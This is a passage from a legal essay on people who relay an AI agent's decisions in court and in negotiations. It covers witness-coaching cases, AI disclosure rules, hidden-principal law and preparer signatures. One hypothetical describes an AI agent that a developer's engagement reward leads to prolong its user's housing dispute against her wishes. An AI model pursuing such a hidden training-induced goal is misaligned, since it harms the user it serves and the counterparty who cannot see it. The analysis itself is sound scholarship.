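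Lena could even comply with one of these orders by denying that AI drafted her filing. Suppose the agent tells her to reject the landlord's offer and bring a counterclaim, and she writes the paper herself. In the order, Judge Wang asks about AI use "in preparing the filing," which arguably covers the agent's instructions. But one of the order's acceptable sample certificates states only that generative AI "was not used to draft this filing." Lena could sign that truthfully even though the agent had made every decision in the case.

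New York's committee said its policy still lets courts ask about AI after someone files a paper, for example when a judge suspects that a citation was invented. An agent that cites only real cases would not give the judge that reason to ask.

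## Testimony and live hearings, where the words must be the speaker's own

Court rules on AI in filings cover written submissions, not what people say at a hearing. A person without a lawyer who speaks at a hearing may be arguing or giving evidence, and an AI's help affects the two very differently.

### Why evidence differs from argument

If Lena tells the judge that a tenant may owe less rent for a home without heat, the judge can look up the law and decide whether she is right. The argument is equally good whether Lena, a lawyer or a chatbot thought of it. But the judge can't look up whether her heating was off for seven weeks. Her statement about that is valuable because she was in the apartment, and the landlord can test it by asking how she remembers the date or whether she called him. If a chatbot supplies her answers, the court isn't hearing what she remembers, even though it sounds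 that way.

Coaching can damage evidence even if nobody intends to lie. In *Momodou* (2005), the English Court of Appeal explained that an honest witness may unconsciously shift the emphasis of her account to fit what she thinks is a better version. A dishonest witness quickly learns which parts of her story to improve. English criminal courts therefore forbid anyone to train witnesses on their evidence, but allow explanations of how a trial works.

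American lawyers have more freedom to prepare a witness. They may rehearse her testimony and suggest clearer wording, but under the American Bar Association's 2023 opinion on witness preparation, they may not signal answers to her while she is testifying. In both countries, a witness under oath must answer the questions herself.

### The witness in smart glasses

In January 2026 the High Court in London tried a dispute over who owned Oneta, a property company. Few documents dated from the time of the disputed deals, so much depended on whether the judge believed the witnesses. One witness, Laimonas Jakstys, said Oneta belonged to his Lithuanian company. He gave evidence through an interpreter, and from the start he paused before replying, even after she had finished translating the question.

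Sarah Walker, the barrister questioning the witness, told the judge that she could hear interference from around him and asked if he could take off his glasses. The interpreter beside him could hear it too. The glasses were smart glasses, and the judge had him remove them. A few questions later, a voice began speaking aloud from the phone in his jacket.

Jakstys denied using the glasses to receive answers and said he thought the voice was ChatGPT. His call log showed several calls that day to a contact named "abra kadabra," the last one three minutes before he was due in the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver. Later in the trial he said that someone had robbed him of both his phones, but he produced no police report.

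In *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), Judge Agnello wrote that the ChatGPT explanation "lacks any credibility." She found that Jakstys had made a call before testifying, that the call had stayed connected to his glasses, and that someone on it had coached him until the court stopped the coaching. She did not find that an AI had coached him. Walker argued that the coach was a Lithuanian lawyer watching the trial by video link, but the judge did not decide who it was.

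The judge had a similar objection to his written statements, which were full of arguments and opinions. He could not answer questions about much of their content because he had no personal knowledge of it, and she concluded that other people had clearly prepared them. Without the glasses, he seemed to her to be sticking to a script. She rejected all his evidence, disbelieved several of his witnesses and ruled for the other side, although a jointly appointed document examiner had seriously doubted that that side's settlement agreement was genuine.

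Judge Agnello did not need a special rule on disclosing smart glasses to do this, because the answers and statements had no value as evidence once she found that they were not really his. But she found out partly by luck, when the glasses made a noise and the phone switched to its loudspeaker. Legal Futures' *High Court*, a legal news report on the case, quotes the barrister Saara Idelbi, who warned that the next coach will be an AI and that text on a lens might not cause the same interference. She also mentioned "tales" of litigants in person already using chatbots' voice modes in court, but these are only anecdotes. Still, the echoborg experiments suggest that an AI's prompting can be hard to recognize even face to face.

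### A witness who prepared with AI

A few months later, in *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal dealt with coaching that apparently did come from an AI. *Witness coaching 2.0*, by the law firm Bristows, calls the case the first appellate authority on AI-generated witness coaching in criminal proceedings.

The complainant in a rape trial was the only prosecution witness. After the first day of questioning, the complainant searched their cloud storage and brought in screenshots showing where they had been that night. At the defense's request, the trial judge ordered a full download of the complainant's phone. The download contained a summary of the complainant's memories and 24 questions that a defense lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The defense did not accept that an AI had written the documents, but the appeal proceeded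 on the basis that it had.

The trial judge decided that a fair trial was no longer possible and stopped the case. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the case will go to a new trial. Lady Justice May (2026), in *R v FGD*, gave two main reasons. The complainant's main account came from a police interview recorded long before they used AI, so only their answers to the defense's questions were in doubt. The AI's coaching was also fully recorded, whereas a human coach usually works "behind closed doors," so the jury could read all of it and decide how far to trust the answers.

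The court disapproved of what the complainant had done. May wrote that coaching "by any means" is forbidden, and that courts may have to consider excluding evidence in extreme cases. She wanted all witnesses to be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare.

The record she describes is an advantage of AI over human coaches. In the Oneta case, the judge never learned what the voice on the phone had told Jakstys. But a record helps only if it survives and the court obtains it. In *FGD*, the documents came to light only because the judge had ordered the download for another reason, and the appeal judges were uneasy about how intrusive that order was. If the court had asked the complainant about AI before they testified, it might have obtained the same documents without searching the whole phone.

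### An avatar and an earpiece

In March 2025, appeal judges switched off an AI avatar that Jerome Dewald, a New Yorker, was using to argue his appeal in an employment dispute. Dewald was not giving evidence, because appeals courts decide cases on argument and the existing record. If an argument is as good as its reasons, it may seem odd that the judges minded who delivered it.

Dewald had permission to play a video of his argument, and the judges expected to see him in it. A younger-looking man appeared instead. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was Dewald's lawyer. Dewald said he had generated the man, who was not real. She told him that he should have mentioned this when he applied, and that she did not appreciate "being misled." He then argued the case himself. He later explained that he had hoped to avoid mumbling and had first tried to make a digital copy of himself.

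The complaint about being misled is fair. Dewald's application led the judges to expect him in the video, and they relied on that expectation when they gave permission. One more sentence in the application would have prevented the problem. The copy of himself he originally wanted to use would have been worse, because the judges might never have noticed it.

Judges can also ask questions during live argument, which they can't do with a recording, whether it shows a human or an avatar. That is a reason to require Dewald to be present and prepared, but it doesn't explain why he should have to disclose how he made the video.

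DoNotPay, an American company that sold AI help with consumer disputes, planned to go further. In January 2023 its chief executive, Joshua Browder, announced that the company's AI would help a defendant fight a traffic ticket in court. A phone would listen to the hearing, and the AI would tell the defendant through an earpiece what to say. Browder kept the name of the court secret. He argued that the earpiece was permissible because some courts allow hearing aids that connect to a phone.

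Browder dropped the plan before the hearing, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution and possibly jail. They objected to the unlicensed practice of law, so nobody tested whether the defendant would have had to tell the judge about the AI. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without checking whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000 to settle.

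The defendant in this plan would have been a relay, and also a front unless someone told the judge. If he had only argued that a sign was missing or that the officer had used the wrong procedure, the judge could have assessed those points without knowing about the earpiece. But a traffic defendant will probably have to say how fast he was driving. If the AI had supplied that answer, it would have done what the voice on the phone did for Jakstys.

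### McKenzie friends as a model

England already has a way for a litigant in person to receive advice during a hearing. In *McKenzie v McKenzie* (1970), an Australian barrister who was not qualified in England sat beside a man representing himself in a divorce case and quietly prompted him. The trial judge stopped the barrister from helping. The Court of Appeal held that the man had been entitled to the help and ordered a new trial. Lay helpers of this kind are now called McKenzie friends.

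Under practice guidance that senior English judges issued in 2010, a McKenzie friend may take notes, help with the papers and quietly give advice. He may not speak for the litigant, question witnesses, sign court documents or manage the case. The litigant should tell the judge as soon as possible who the friend will be, and the friend should describe his experience in writing and confirm that he has no interest in the case. The judge can refuse or end the help if, for example, the friend is "using the litigant as a puppet."

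That last phrase describes a relay well. The guidance doesn't mention AI, but most of its conditions could apply to an AI adviser on a laptop.

| Condition for a McKenzie friend | Could an AI adviser meet it? |
|---|---|
| The litigant tells the judge who is helping | Yes, by naming the product and saying what it will do |
| The friend describes his experience and confirms he has no interest in the case | Only in part, because the AI cannot vouch for itself and the company behind it knows nothing about the case |
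| The friend keeps the case confidential | Depends on the provider's terms and settings |
| The friend advises quietly and does not address the court | Yes, if it shows text only to the litigant; an avatar like Dewald's would not qualify |
| The friend does not manage the case | Yes if it only drafts or advises; no if it decides |
| The judge can stop the help | Yes, by having the litigant put the device away |

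The model's main strength is that disclosure normally leads to permission. Lena would have a reason to mention her AI at the start, because she could then use it openly, under any conditions the judge set.

However, the model depends partly on the friend being visible to everyone. A judge who notices whispering before every reply can guess who is really answering. If Lena is looking at a laptop, he can't tell whether she is reading her own notes or an AI's instructions. He could deal with this by occasionally asking her to close it and explain something.

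A friend helping a litigant must also stop while she gives evidence. He may suggest questions for her to ask the landlord, but he may not whisper answers when the landlord's lawyer questions her. An AI adviser would need the same limit, so Lena would have to switch it off before testifying.

### What the Civil Justice Council recommends

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, treats argument and evidence differently in its proposals on AI. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), proposed no AI declaration for statements of case (an English term for pleadings) or written arguments, provided that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. For most trial witness statements, a lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, or changed it by "strengthening, diluting or rephrasing"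 the evidence. Transcription and corrections of spelling or grammar would not count as either.

The proposal for witness statements reinforces an older rule that a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. English lawyers commonly write out what a witness tells them, and the rule allows this. The council was concerned that an AI might improve the account, and that nobody could detect this afterwards without notes or a recording of the interview.

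Most respondents to the consultation agreed that lawyers' arguments needed no declaration, but they were divided over witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). The working group wondered whether existing safeguards, such as cross-examination, might be enough. Cross-examination exposed the weakness of Jakstys's statements, but most civil cases settle before trial, so nobody questions their witnesses in court.

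The final report, published at the end of October 2026, made 15 recommendations, which Local Government Lawyer summarizes in *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. A separate committee would still have to turn the recommendations into rules.

| Who | What they would have to declare |
|---|---|
| Witnesses of fact | That no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statement |
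| Expert witnesses | Any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their report, in enough detail for others to test it |
| Lawyers, for pleadings and written arguments | Nothing about AI |
| Litigants in person | Still to be decided; the council should consider guidance urgently |

The interim report placed the duty on the lawyer, but the final report places it on the witness. That makes sense because only the witness knows whether she showed a draft to a chatbot before she met her lawyer. Carolino (2026) points out in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration concerns what AI did to the evidence and does not ban any particular tool. The working group's stated aim is "to secure the integrity of the witness's evidence" (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026).

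Experts fall between witnesses and lawyers. They give evidence, but their evidence is opinion based on reasoning, so an AI's analysis can properly be part of it if other people can check it. The interim report cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts in which 20 percent had used AI in their expert witness work. It also mentions a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information. Shortly after the final report appeared, a British judge told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

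An order from North Carolina makes a similar distinction, requiring people to disclose evidence made with AI but not pleadings drafted with it. The federal court in the west of the state does nearly the reverse by banning AI in lawyers' briefs. The first order is better reasoned, because a judge can check a brief's citations but may have no way to tell that an AI produced a photograph or a recording. It is less clear whether a real witness's statement counts as AI-made evidence if a chatbot has reworded it. The English declaration addresses that case directly.

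### People who argue and testify in the same hearing

The Civil Justice Council left litigants in person out of both reports because its terms of reference covered lawyers and experts. In the interim report, it acknowledged that a declaration might at least warn the court about unreliable material, but noted that people might ignore the requirement and that courts should not discourage a tool that helps people without lawyers. Under existing guidance, judges in England and Wales may ask a litigant in person whether she used a chatbot and what she did to check the result.

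The council's main reason for not requiring declarations with arguments was that a named lawyer takes responsibility for them, but a litigant in person has no such lawyer. Its other reason still applies, since a judge can assess an argument on its merits whoever wrote it. That is enough to excuse a litigant from disclosing AI help with an argument, but it does not justify letting an AI change her evidence.

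This is difficult because she usually provides both, often in the same document or even sentence. Suppose Lena's case were in an English court under the recommended witness declaration. She could probably sign it if a chatbot had only corrected the grammar in her witness statement, but probably not if it had turned her notes into a fluent account, because that might have changed the emphasis of what she remembered. If it had advised her to stress that the cold kept her awake, it would have influenced her evidence even if she typed every word herself.

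The recommended declaration therefore covers an AI's influence on testimony it did not draft, which most American rules on AI in filings miss. But it covers only influence on the witness's account. If Lena's agent decided to bring the counterclaim but left her description of the apartment alone, she could truthfully sign the declaration without revealing that the agent was running her case.

At a hearing, the judge can separate Lena's roles as advocate and witness more easily than a form can. He could let her consult her AI agent while she argues, as she might consult a McKenzie friend, and have her put the device away before she takes the oath. Even if the agent has made every decision in her case, she can say when the heating failed and how cold the rooms were. If the agent wrote in the counterclaim that the heating was off for 12 weeks and Lena remembers seven, the landlord's lawyer will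 ask her about the difference, and she will have to answer without the agent's help.

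## Hidden principals in lawsuits and contracts

Questioning Lena about the heating can show what she remembers, but not whose decisions she is carrying out. Courts and counterparties faced that problem long before AI, when people lent their names to somebody else's lawsuit or deal. In law, the hidden person is called the principal, the one on whose behalf and under whose control an agent acts. Rules on hidden principals concern who owns, funds or controls a case rather than who wrote the papers, so they may suit a relay better than the rules on ghostwriting.

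### Whose claim it is

Federal Rule 17(a)(1) requires a lawsuit to proceed "in the name of the real party in interest," meaning the person who holds the right (reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)*). Executors, guardians, trustees and a few others may sue for someone else's benefit. According to The Federal Rule Book, if the wrong person sues, the court must allow a reasonable time to bring in the right one before dismissing the case. The rule mainly protects defendants, who could otherwise win against one plaintiff and then be sued again by the claim's true owner.

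Judges have their own reasons for asking who is behind a plaintiff. A judge who owns shares in a hidden backer may have to step aside. In some cases, a federal court's power to hear the dispute depends on which states a company's owners are citizens of. The public also has an interest, which Judge Posner described as a "right to know who is using their courts."

Lena is the real party in interest under Rule 17 because the apartment was hers, so the counterclaim belongs to her. This is true even if her AI agent chose every step, because the rule does not depend on who makes the decisions. The owner of a claim usually also controls it, but in a series of patent cases in Delaware, a judge came to suspect that the owners had no control over theirs.

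### Patent owners who left the decisions to others

In April 2022 Chief Judge Colm Connolly of the federal trial court in Delaware issued two standing orders for all his civil cases. One required limited liability companies to name every owner, following the chain of ownership up to the last individual or corporation. The other required parties to disclose litigation funders, who pay for someone else's lawsuit, usually in return for a share of the winnings. A party had to name its funder, describe what the funder stood to gain, and say whether decisions about the litigation or a settlement needed the funder's approval.

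That July, the lawyer for a company suing Amazon over patents could not tell the judge who owned the company, and Amazon's lawyer didn't know either. "Don't you want to know who's suing you?" the judge asked, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Nimitz Technologies LLC v. CNET Media, Inc* (2022). Amazon then told the judge that the plaintiff seemed to be an extension of IP Edge, a Texas firm that makes money from patents. The judge's law clerk searched patent office records and found the same IP Edge e-mail address on a filing for another plaintiff, Nimitz Technologies.

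The judge ordered the owners of several of these companies to appear in court. Mark Hall, the sole owner of Nimitz, testified on November 4. His company had filed 11 lawsuits in Delaware over a single patent, for which he had paid nothing. Mavexar, a consulting firm affiliated with IP Edge, had offered him the patent as an opportunity. He would receive 10 percent of the proceeds and, as he understood it, cover any losses. He had earned $4,000. He did not know about the lawsuits before the lawyers filed them, and he heard about settlements afterwards.

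Hau Bui ran a food truck and a fried chicken restaurant. He also owned Mellaconic, which had filed 19 patent lawsuits in the same court. A friend, IP Edge's office manager Linh Deitz, had offered him a "passive income" from patents. His share was 5 percent, which had come to about $11,000. Mavexar sent him documents to approve or reject, and he had never rejected one. He agreed that he did whatever Mavexar advised because he lacked the knowledge to object.

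Bui's contract with Mavexar called his company the "final decision maker" on litigation and licensing, but in practice he had little more than a formal veto, like the one Lena's "approve" button gives her.

The lawyers had little contact with the owners either. Jimmy Chong, who had filed more than 770 patent cases in that court since 2019, said he had not spoken to Sally Pugal, the owner of one client, before he sued on the client's behalf. He had dealt with Mavexar instead. This troubled the judge because the professional rules require that the client decide whether to settle.

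Judge Connolly then ordered the companies to produce records, including their correspondence with Mavexar and IP Edge. Nimitz asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, to block the order, and the court refused in *In re Nimitz Technologies LLC* (2022). It reasoned that the judge's concerns related to possible legal issues in the case or to proper practice before his court, and that he wasn't collecting information merely to inform the public. Nimitz could still claim that particular documents were privileged and ask the judge to keep them sealed. The Federal Circuit took no position on whether anyone had broken a rule.

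The records showed much of what had happened, and the judge described it in *Nimitz Technologies LLC v. CNET Media, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2023). France Brevets, a fund owned by the French government, had owned the patent and transferred it to another company in Bui's name in return for 35 percent of the revenue. In August 2021 a director of IP Edge sent the lawyer George Pazuniak charts comparing the patent with the websites of four possible targets. Pazuniak asked who owned the patent. An IP Edge employee replied, "We bought the patents from France Brevets," and named Nimitz, a company that did not exist until the next day, as the plaintiff.

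Judge Connolly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware concluded that IP Edge really owned the patents and that the lawyers had served IP Edge and Mavexar, not the plaintiff companies that were supposedly their clients. In a later order in *Swirlate IP LLC v. Quantela, Inc.*, he described those plaintiff companies as "empty vessels" set up in the names of relatively unsophisticated people. He referred the plaintiffs' lawyers to their state bars and the wider matter to the Justice Department and the patent office.

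Few penalties seem to have followed. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Monetizer IP Edge Rebrands Following Investigations* (2026) reports that the patent office publicly reprimanded one of Mellaconic's lawyers in March 2026. It also reports that IP Edge's co-founder, Gautham Bodepudi, says every regulator that contacted the firm closed its inquiry without finding misconduct, and that he says the Delaware cases ended in November 2025 with no finding that anyone had violated a disclosure requirement. Pazuniak has said the companies' lawyers followed the law. The Delaware cases are therefore better evidence of what a judge can find out about a front than of what the law forbids.

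### Ordering the front to appear

Lori LaPray, a Texas paralegal, was the sole owner of Backertop Licensing, another company linked to IP Edge. She attended one hearing in Delaware but refused to return for a second, citing her work and her children. She also relied on Federal Rule 45, under which a subpoena generally can't make a witness travel more than 100 miles. Judge Connolly held her in contempt and fined her $200 for each day the court was open until she appeared.

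The Federal Circuit upheld the order and the fine. In *Backertop Licensing LLC v. Canary Connect, Inc.*, Judge Hughes (2024) explained that Rule 45 covers subpoenas from parties and their lawyers, not a judge's own order to appear. LaPray was Backertop's only representative, and Connolly needed to see her in person to decide whether to believe her. Hughes accepted that another judge might have settled for a video call. Backertop had dropped its lawsuits by then, but that did not end the inquiry.

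By September 2024 the fine had reached $53,000, although Connolly regarded LaPray as "to a large extent" a victim, according to RPX's *Judge Connolly Sends “Strong Signal* (2024). He said that reducing the fine would "send a terrible message" to IP Edge and Mavexar (Bloomberg Law's *Judge’s Rare Rebuke of Lawyers Shakes Up Patent-Funding Probe*). In practice, the court pressured the people behind the lawsuits by fining a woman who had little control over the litigation.

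These rulings suggest that a federal judge who suspected Lena of relaying an AI's decisions could order her to come in and explain. State judges have similar powers over the parties in front of them. The order would probably expose the arrangement, as it did with Hall and Bui, who answered frankly once asked.

Finding out who was behind the suit would be harder in Lena's case. When Hall couldn't explain why he had paid nothing for a patent, he said it "would be a better question for Mavexar," and the judge could pursue Mavexar's correspondence. Lena could only point to an app. The judge might ask for her chat log, but it could be protected work product, and it would lead to another person only if somebody else had given the agent its instructions. The Delaware companies also needed lawyers, because a company cannot represent itself in federal court, and the judge could question those lawyers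 and refer them for discipline. An individual like Lena can represent herself, so someone who wants to run a case through her doesn't need a lawyer.

### What parties must say about funders

The Delaware funding order, unlike the court rules on AI in filings, requires a party to disclose whether someone outside the case must approve decisions in it. But the order applies only to a party whose funder pays lawyers' fees or other costs on a "non-recourse" basis, meaning that the party owes nothing back if the case fails. The funder must also receive a stake in the outcome or some non-monetary result.

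Mavexar's contract with Bui's company treated the litigation costs as loans, which the company would have to repay even if it lost. Pazuniak likewise told the judge that Nimitz had received no non-recourse funding "of any sort." If the loans were genuine, the order did not require anyone to disclose them, even though Mavexar was making the decisions. A disclosure duty that depends on the funding terms can therefore fail to reveal who controls a lawsuit.

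The order wouldn't cover Lena's agent either, because she pays the provider a subscription and it gains nothing from the result. If the provider paid her filing fees in return for a share of the counterclaim, the order would apply, and she would have to say whether the provider could veto a settlement. Parties without a funder don't have to file anything, so the absence of a disclosure is as ambiguous as a missing certificate in a Florida family case.

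No uniform federal rule yet governs the disclosure of litigation funders. By 2018, 24 of the 94 federal trial courts and six appeals courts required some disclosure of funders, according to a survey that Judge Connolly cites. The federal committee on civil rules has had a national requirement on its agenda for more than a decade (Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2026)). It set up a subcommittee in October 2024, after more than 120 companies had pressed it to act, and decided a year later to keep studying the question (Dechert (2025)). In April 2026 it supported continuing the project (Law360, *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules*).

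Two business groups asked the committee in March 2026 to make parties name any outside funder with a financial interest and hand over the funding agreement (Institute for Legal Reform's *LCJ and ILR Submit Proposal on TPLF Disclosure to Federal Advisory Committee* (2026)). According to a letter from the groups, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Legal Groups Push for Mandatory Disclosure of Litigation Funders* (2026), funders have told the committee that they do not control the lawsuits they finance. The agreements would help test that claim, but they would not reveal an AI that controls a case without paying for it.

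### When an agent may keep quiet

Outside court, people have more freedom to hide whom they are acting for. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, distinguishes three situations in section 1.04. Sections 6.01 to 6.03 state who is bound when an authorized agent makes a contract.

| Principal | What the other side knows | Who is bound to the other side |
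|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | That the agent acts for someone, and for whom | The principal, and the agent only if they agree to it |
| Unidentified | That the agent acts for someone, but not for whom | The principal, and the agent too unless they agree otherwise |
| Undisclosed | Nothing about a principal | The agent, and the principal too unless the contract excludes it |

The law allows an undisclosed principal partly because secrecy can have a legitimate purpose. In the 1960s, Disney bought land for its Florida theme park through companies that hid its name, because sellers would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. The seller also has a remedy. He can enforce the contract against the agent, because the agent is the person he thought he was dealing with, and usually against the principal too once he discovers it.

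Lying about the principal is riskier than keeping quiet. Under section 6.11(4), the other side may cancel the contract if the agent falsely said that she was not acting for anyone and either she or the principal had notice that the other side would not have dealt with that principal. If the other side would have accepted the principal, the lie does not meet this test, though ordinary contract law may still give a remedy.

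An AI is not a principal under these rules. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organization, a government or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The official commentary says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for wrong fare advice from its website's chatbot.

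A person who relays an AI's instructions is therefore bound as if she had acted alone. This gives her counterparty some protection, because it can enforce the deal against her. It also means she can truthfully say she isn't acting for anyone, even when an AI makes all her decisions.

### One settlement with three kinds of AI behind it

Suppose the landlord calls Lena to settle, and she again reads him the agent's replies. They agree that he will forgive the $3,000, she will drop the counterclaim, and she may stay until December or pass the lease to a new tenant. She signs the agreement.

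**The AI serves Lena.** She told it to get her the best deal it could, and it tried. She is the party to the settlement, and the landlord can enforce it against her. The result would probably be the same if the AI had accepted his offer by e-mail before she saw it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, recognizes contracts made through a program without a person's review, if the parties have agreed to deal electronically.

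If the landlord had asked, "Is this your own decision?" and Lena had read out "yes," section 6.11(4) would not help him, because there is no hidden principal. General contract law lets a person cancel an agreement made because of a fraudulent or important false statement, if he had good reason to rely on it. The landlord would have to show that the answer affected his consent. He might succeed if he had offered more because he thought Lena was determined to fight, but not if he just wanted to end the case.

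**The AI serves a company.** The company that owns the app rents apartments to tourists and wants Lena's lease. It pays her $500 to negotiate as the app directs and then pass the lease on. She has agreed to act for the company and under its control, so she is its agent and it is an undisclosed principal. The company is a party to the settlement unless the terms exclude it. If the landlord had already turned the company away, and Lena told him she wasn't acting for anyone else, he could probably cancel the settlement. If he never asked, her silence alone would not normally let him cancel.

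The landlord is worse off under agency law if the company has deceived Lena too. If she believes the app is working for her, she hasn't agreed to act for the company that owns it, so she is not the company's agent. The company has shaped the settlement without becoming a party to it. The landlord might sue the company for fraud if it used Lena to pass him false statements, but he would first have to discover its role, and Lena couldn't tell him because she wouldn't know.

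Rule 17 would not expose the company in either case, because Lena owned the counterclaim throughout, unless she had sold it. Judge Connolly's funding order could apply if the company had paid her court costs to obtain the lease, because the order covers funders who want something other than money. Lena's answer to his question about who must approve a settlement would then reveal the arrangement, if she knew enough to answer.

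**The AI pursues a goal nobody set.** Suppose the agent tends to prolong disputes because its developer rewarded it during training for keeping users engaged. The developer wanted loyal customers and Lena wanted to keep her home, but neither wanted a longer dispute. The agent insists on monthly inspections and written reports, which will give it more to argue about.

If the landlord asks whether Lena is acting for anyone, she can truthfully say no, because there is no owner or funder to name. The law treats the AI agent as her tool and the terms as hers, so he can enforce them, and he could have refused the inspections when he read the draft. But he couldn't learn from the draft that the agent will be answering his letters for the rest of the year. He would learn this only if he asked who chose the terms and who will handle the next disagreement, or if Lena told him.

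### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Several laws now require people to disclose when an AI is speaking. Lawmakers wrote most of them for chatbots that deal with the public, and their wording does not cover an AI's words when a person relays them.

California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone online while hiding that it is a bot, if the purpose is to deceive the person in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person." Lena's telephone call isn't an online account, and a person is speaking. The law probably wouldn't cover the agent's e-mails either, because it applies to public-facing websites and applications, and settling an eviction is hard to describe as selling goods or services.

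Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025, applies to businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers. A business must disclose the AI if a consumer clearly asks whether she is interacting with one. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk situations, such as when an AI gives advice that a client may rely on for an important personal decision. If the landlord's rental business used a chatbot, Lena might be able to demand an answer, but the law gives the landlord no such right against her. It is less clear whether the law covers a clerk who reads a chatbot's words to a customer, since the customer is talking to a human.

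Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If Lena lived in the EU, the app would have to make this clear to her. The landlord interacts with Lena, not the app, so the provider would meet its duty even if he had never heard of the app.

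Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. A mark in the text on Lena's screen is lost when she reads the words aloud. People who use AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it. This duty does not cover a private negotiation, or text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

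The landlord can protect himself better by asking Lena to state in the settlement that she has read it, has decided to accept it herself, and is not acting for anyone else. If she was secretly acting for a company, the company might then lose the benefit of the deal. If the agent made the decision, the statement would be false even though there is no principal to name. Lena could still sign at the agent's direction, but she would have to read a direct statement about her own part in the decision or sign without reading it.

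## Preparers' signatures and public comments before agencies

Lena's landlord has to think to ask who made her decisions, but a government agency can print the question on a form. People who help others fill in some official forms must already identify themselves, even if they are not lawyers. The clearest examples are the rules for preparers of bankruptcy petitions, tax returns and immigration applications. These rules all predate chatbots, so it matters whether "preparer" can cover an AI, the company that provides it, or neither.

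### Bankruptcy petitions

Section 110 of the federal Bankruptcy Code, *Penalty for persons who negligently or fraudulently prepare bankruptcy petitions*, covers anyone who prepares court documents for a debtor "for compensation," except the debtor's lawyer and that lawyer's staff. The preparer must sign each document and add their own name and address, along with the Social Security number of every individual who helped. If the preparer is a company, an officer or other responsible person signs. The preparer must also declare the fee under penalty of perjury and may not give legal advice, including advice about whether to file for bankruptcy.

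Each failure can cost the preparer up to $500, and the court must triple the fine if the document did not disclose the preparer's identity. The preparer can also owe the debtor at least $2,000 in damages. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld penalties under section 110 in *Negrette v. Pham*. In two cases from 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York granted a request by the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, for triple fines against undisclosed preparers.

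The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided almost 20 years ago that a software company can be a preparer. Jayson Reynoso had paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website that advertised its software as one that "knows the law." He typed in his debts, income and property, and the software chose which property to claim as protected from creditors and produced a complete set of forms.

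The software printed "Not Applicable" in the space for a preparer's signature. It also added a statement, which Reynoso signed under penalty of perjury, that he had prepared the papers by himself on a computer and that nobody had given him legal advice. The official handling his case noticed errors, questioned him and learned about the website. Like Jesse Andre, the prisoner whose helpers e-mailed him a statement denying that he had legal help, Reynoso had relayed a false account, written by his helper, of the help he received.

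The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Jayson Reynoso* (2007) that the software's seller, Frankfort Digital Services, was a preparer because the software did more than copy answers onto a form. It reworded them and determined where they went. The court upheld the fines, an order to refund customers and a ban on preparing petitions in northern California. It also found that Frankfort had practiced law without a license, but took no position on whether other programs would amount to unlicensed practice.

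The preparer in *Reynoso* was the company, Frankfort. An AI can't be a preparer, since it is not a legal person and has no Social Security number. A company that sells an AI tool for completing bankruptcy forms would be in a similar position to Frankfort. The position of a company that sells subscriptions to a general chatbot is less clear, because the customer isn't paying specifically for a petition, though the chatbot may do the same work.

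Section 110 probably does not cover anyone who helps for free. Conventus Law reports that two debtors who used Upsolve, a nonprofit with an online tool for bankruptcy forms, told the court that Upsolve was not a preparer because it charged nothing. Their statement still named Upsolve, so the court learned who had helped. Upsolve now also uses what it calls an "AI Paralegal" to support people while they complete their forms.

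If chatbot providers counted as preparers, they would have to disclose their role and could not give legal advice. A provider would therefore break the law whenever its chatbot recommended filing for bankruptcy, even if one of its officers had signed the petition. The US Trustee pursued Frankfort on this theory. But Bloomberg Law's *AI in Consumer Bankruptcy Creates Privacy Concerns, Panel Says* (2024) reports that when the head of the US Trustee Program discussed ChatGPT at a conference in July 2024, her concern was the privacy of what people upload.

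Bankruptcy courts also want to know about lawyers whose involvement is not disclosed. In *In re Jayson Eric Smith* (2013), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee treated a false statement that no lawyer had taken part as a material misrepresentation.

### Tax returns and immigration forms

Anyone who prepares a federal tax return for pay must have an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the preparer primarily responsible for the return's accuracy must sign it. A preparer who omits the signature or number faces a $50 penalty, adjusted for inflation, up to a yearly limit. Penalties for unreasonable tax positions start at $1,000. The IRS calls paid preparers who don't sign "ghost preparers" and warns taxpayers to avoid them.

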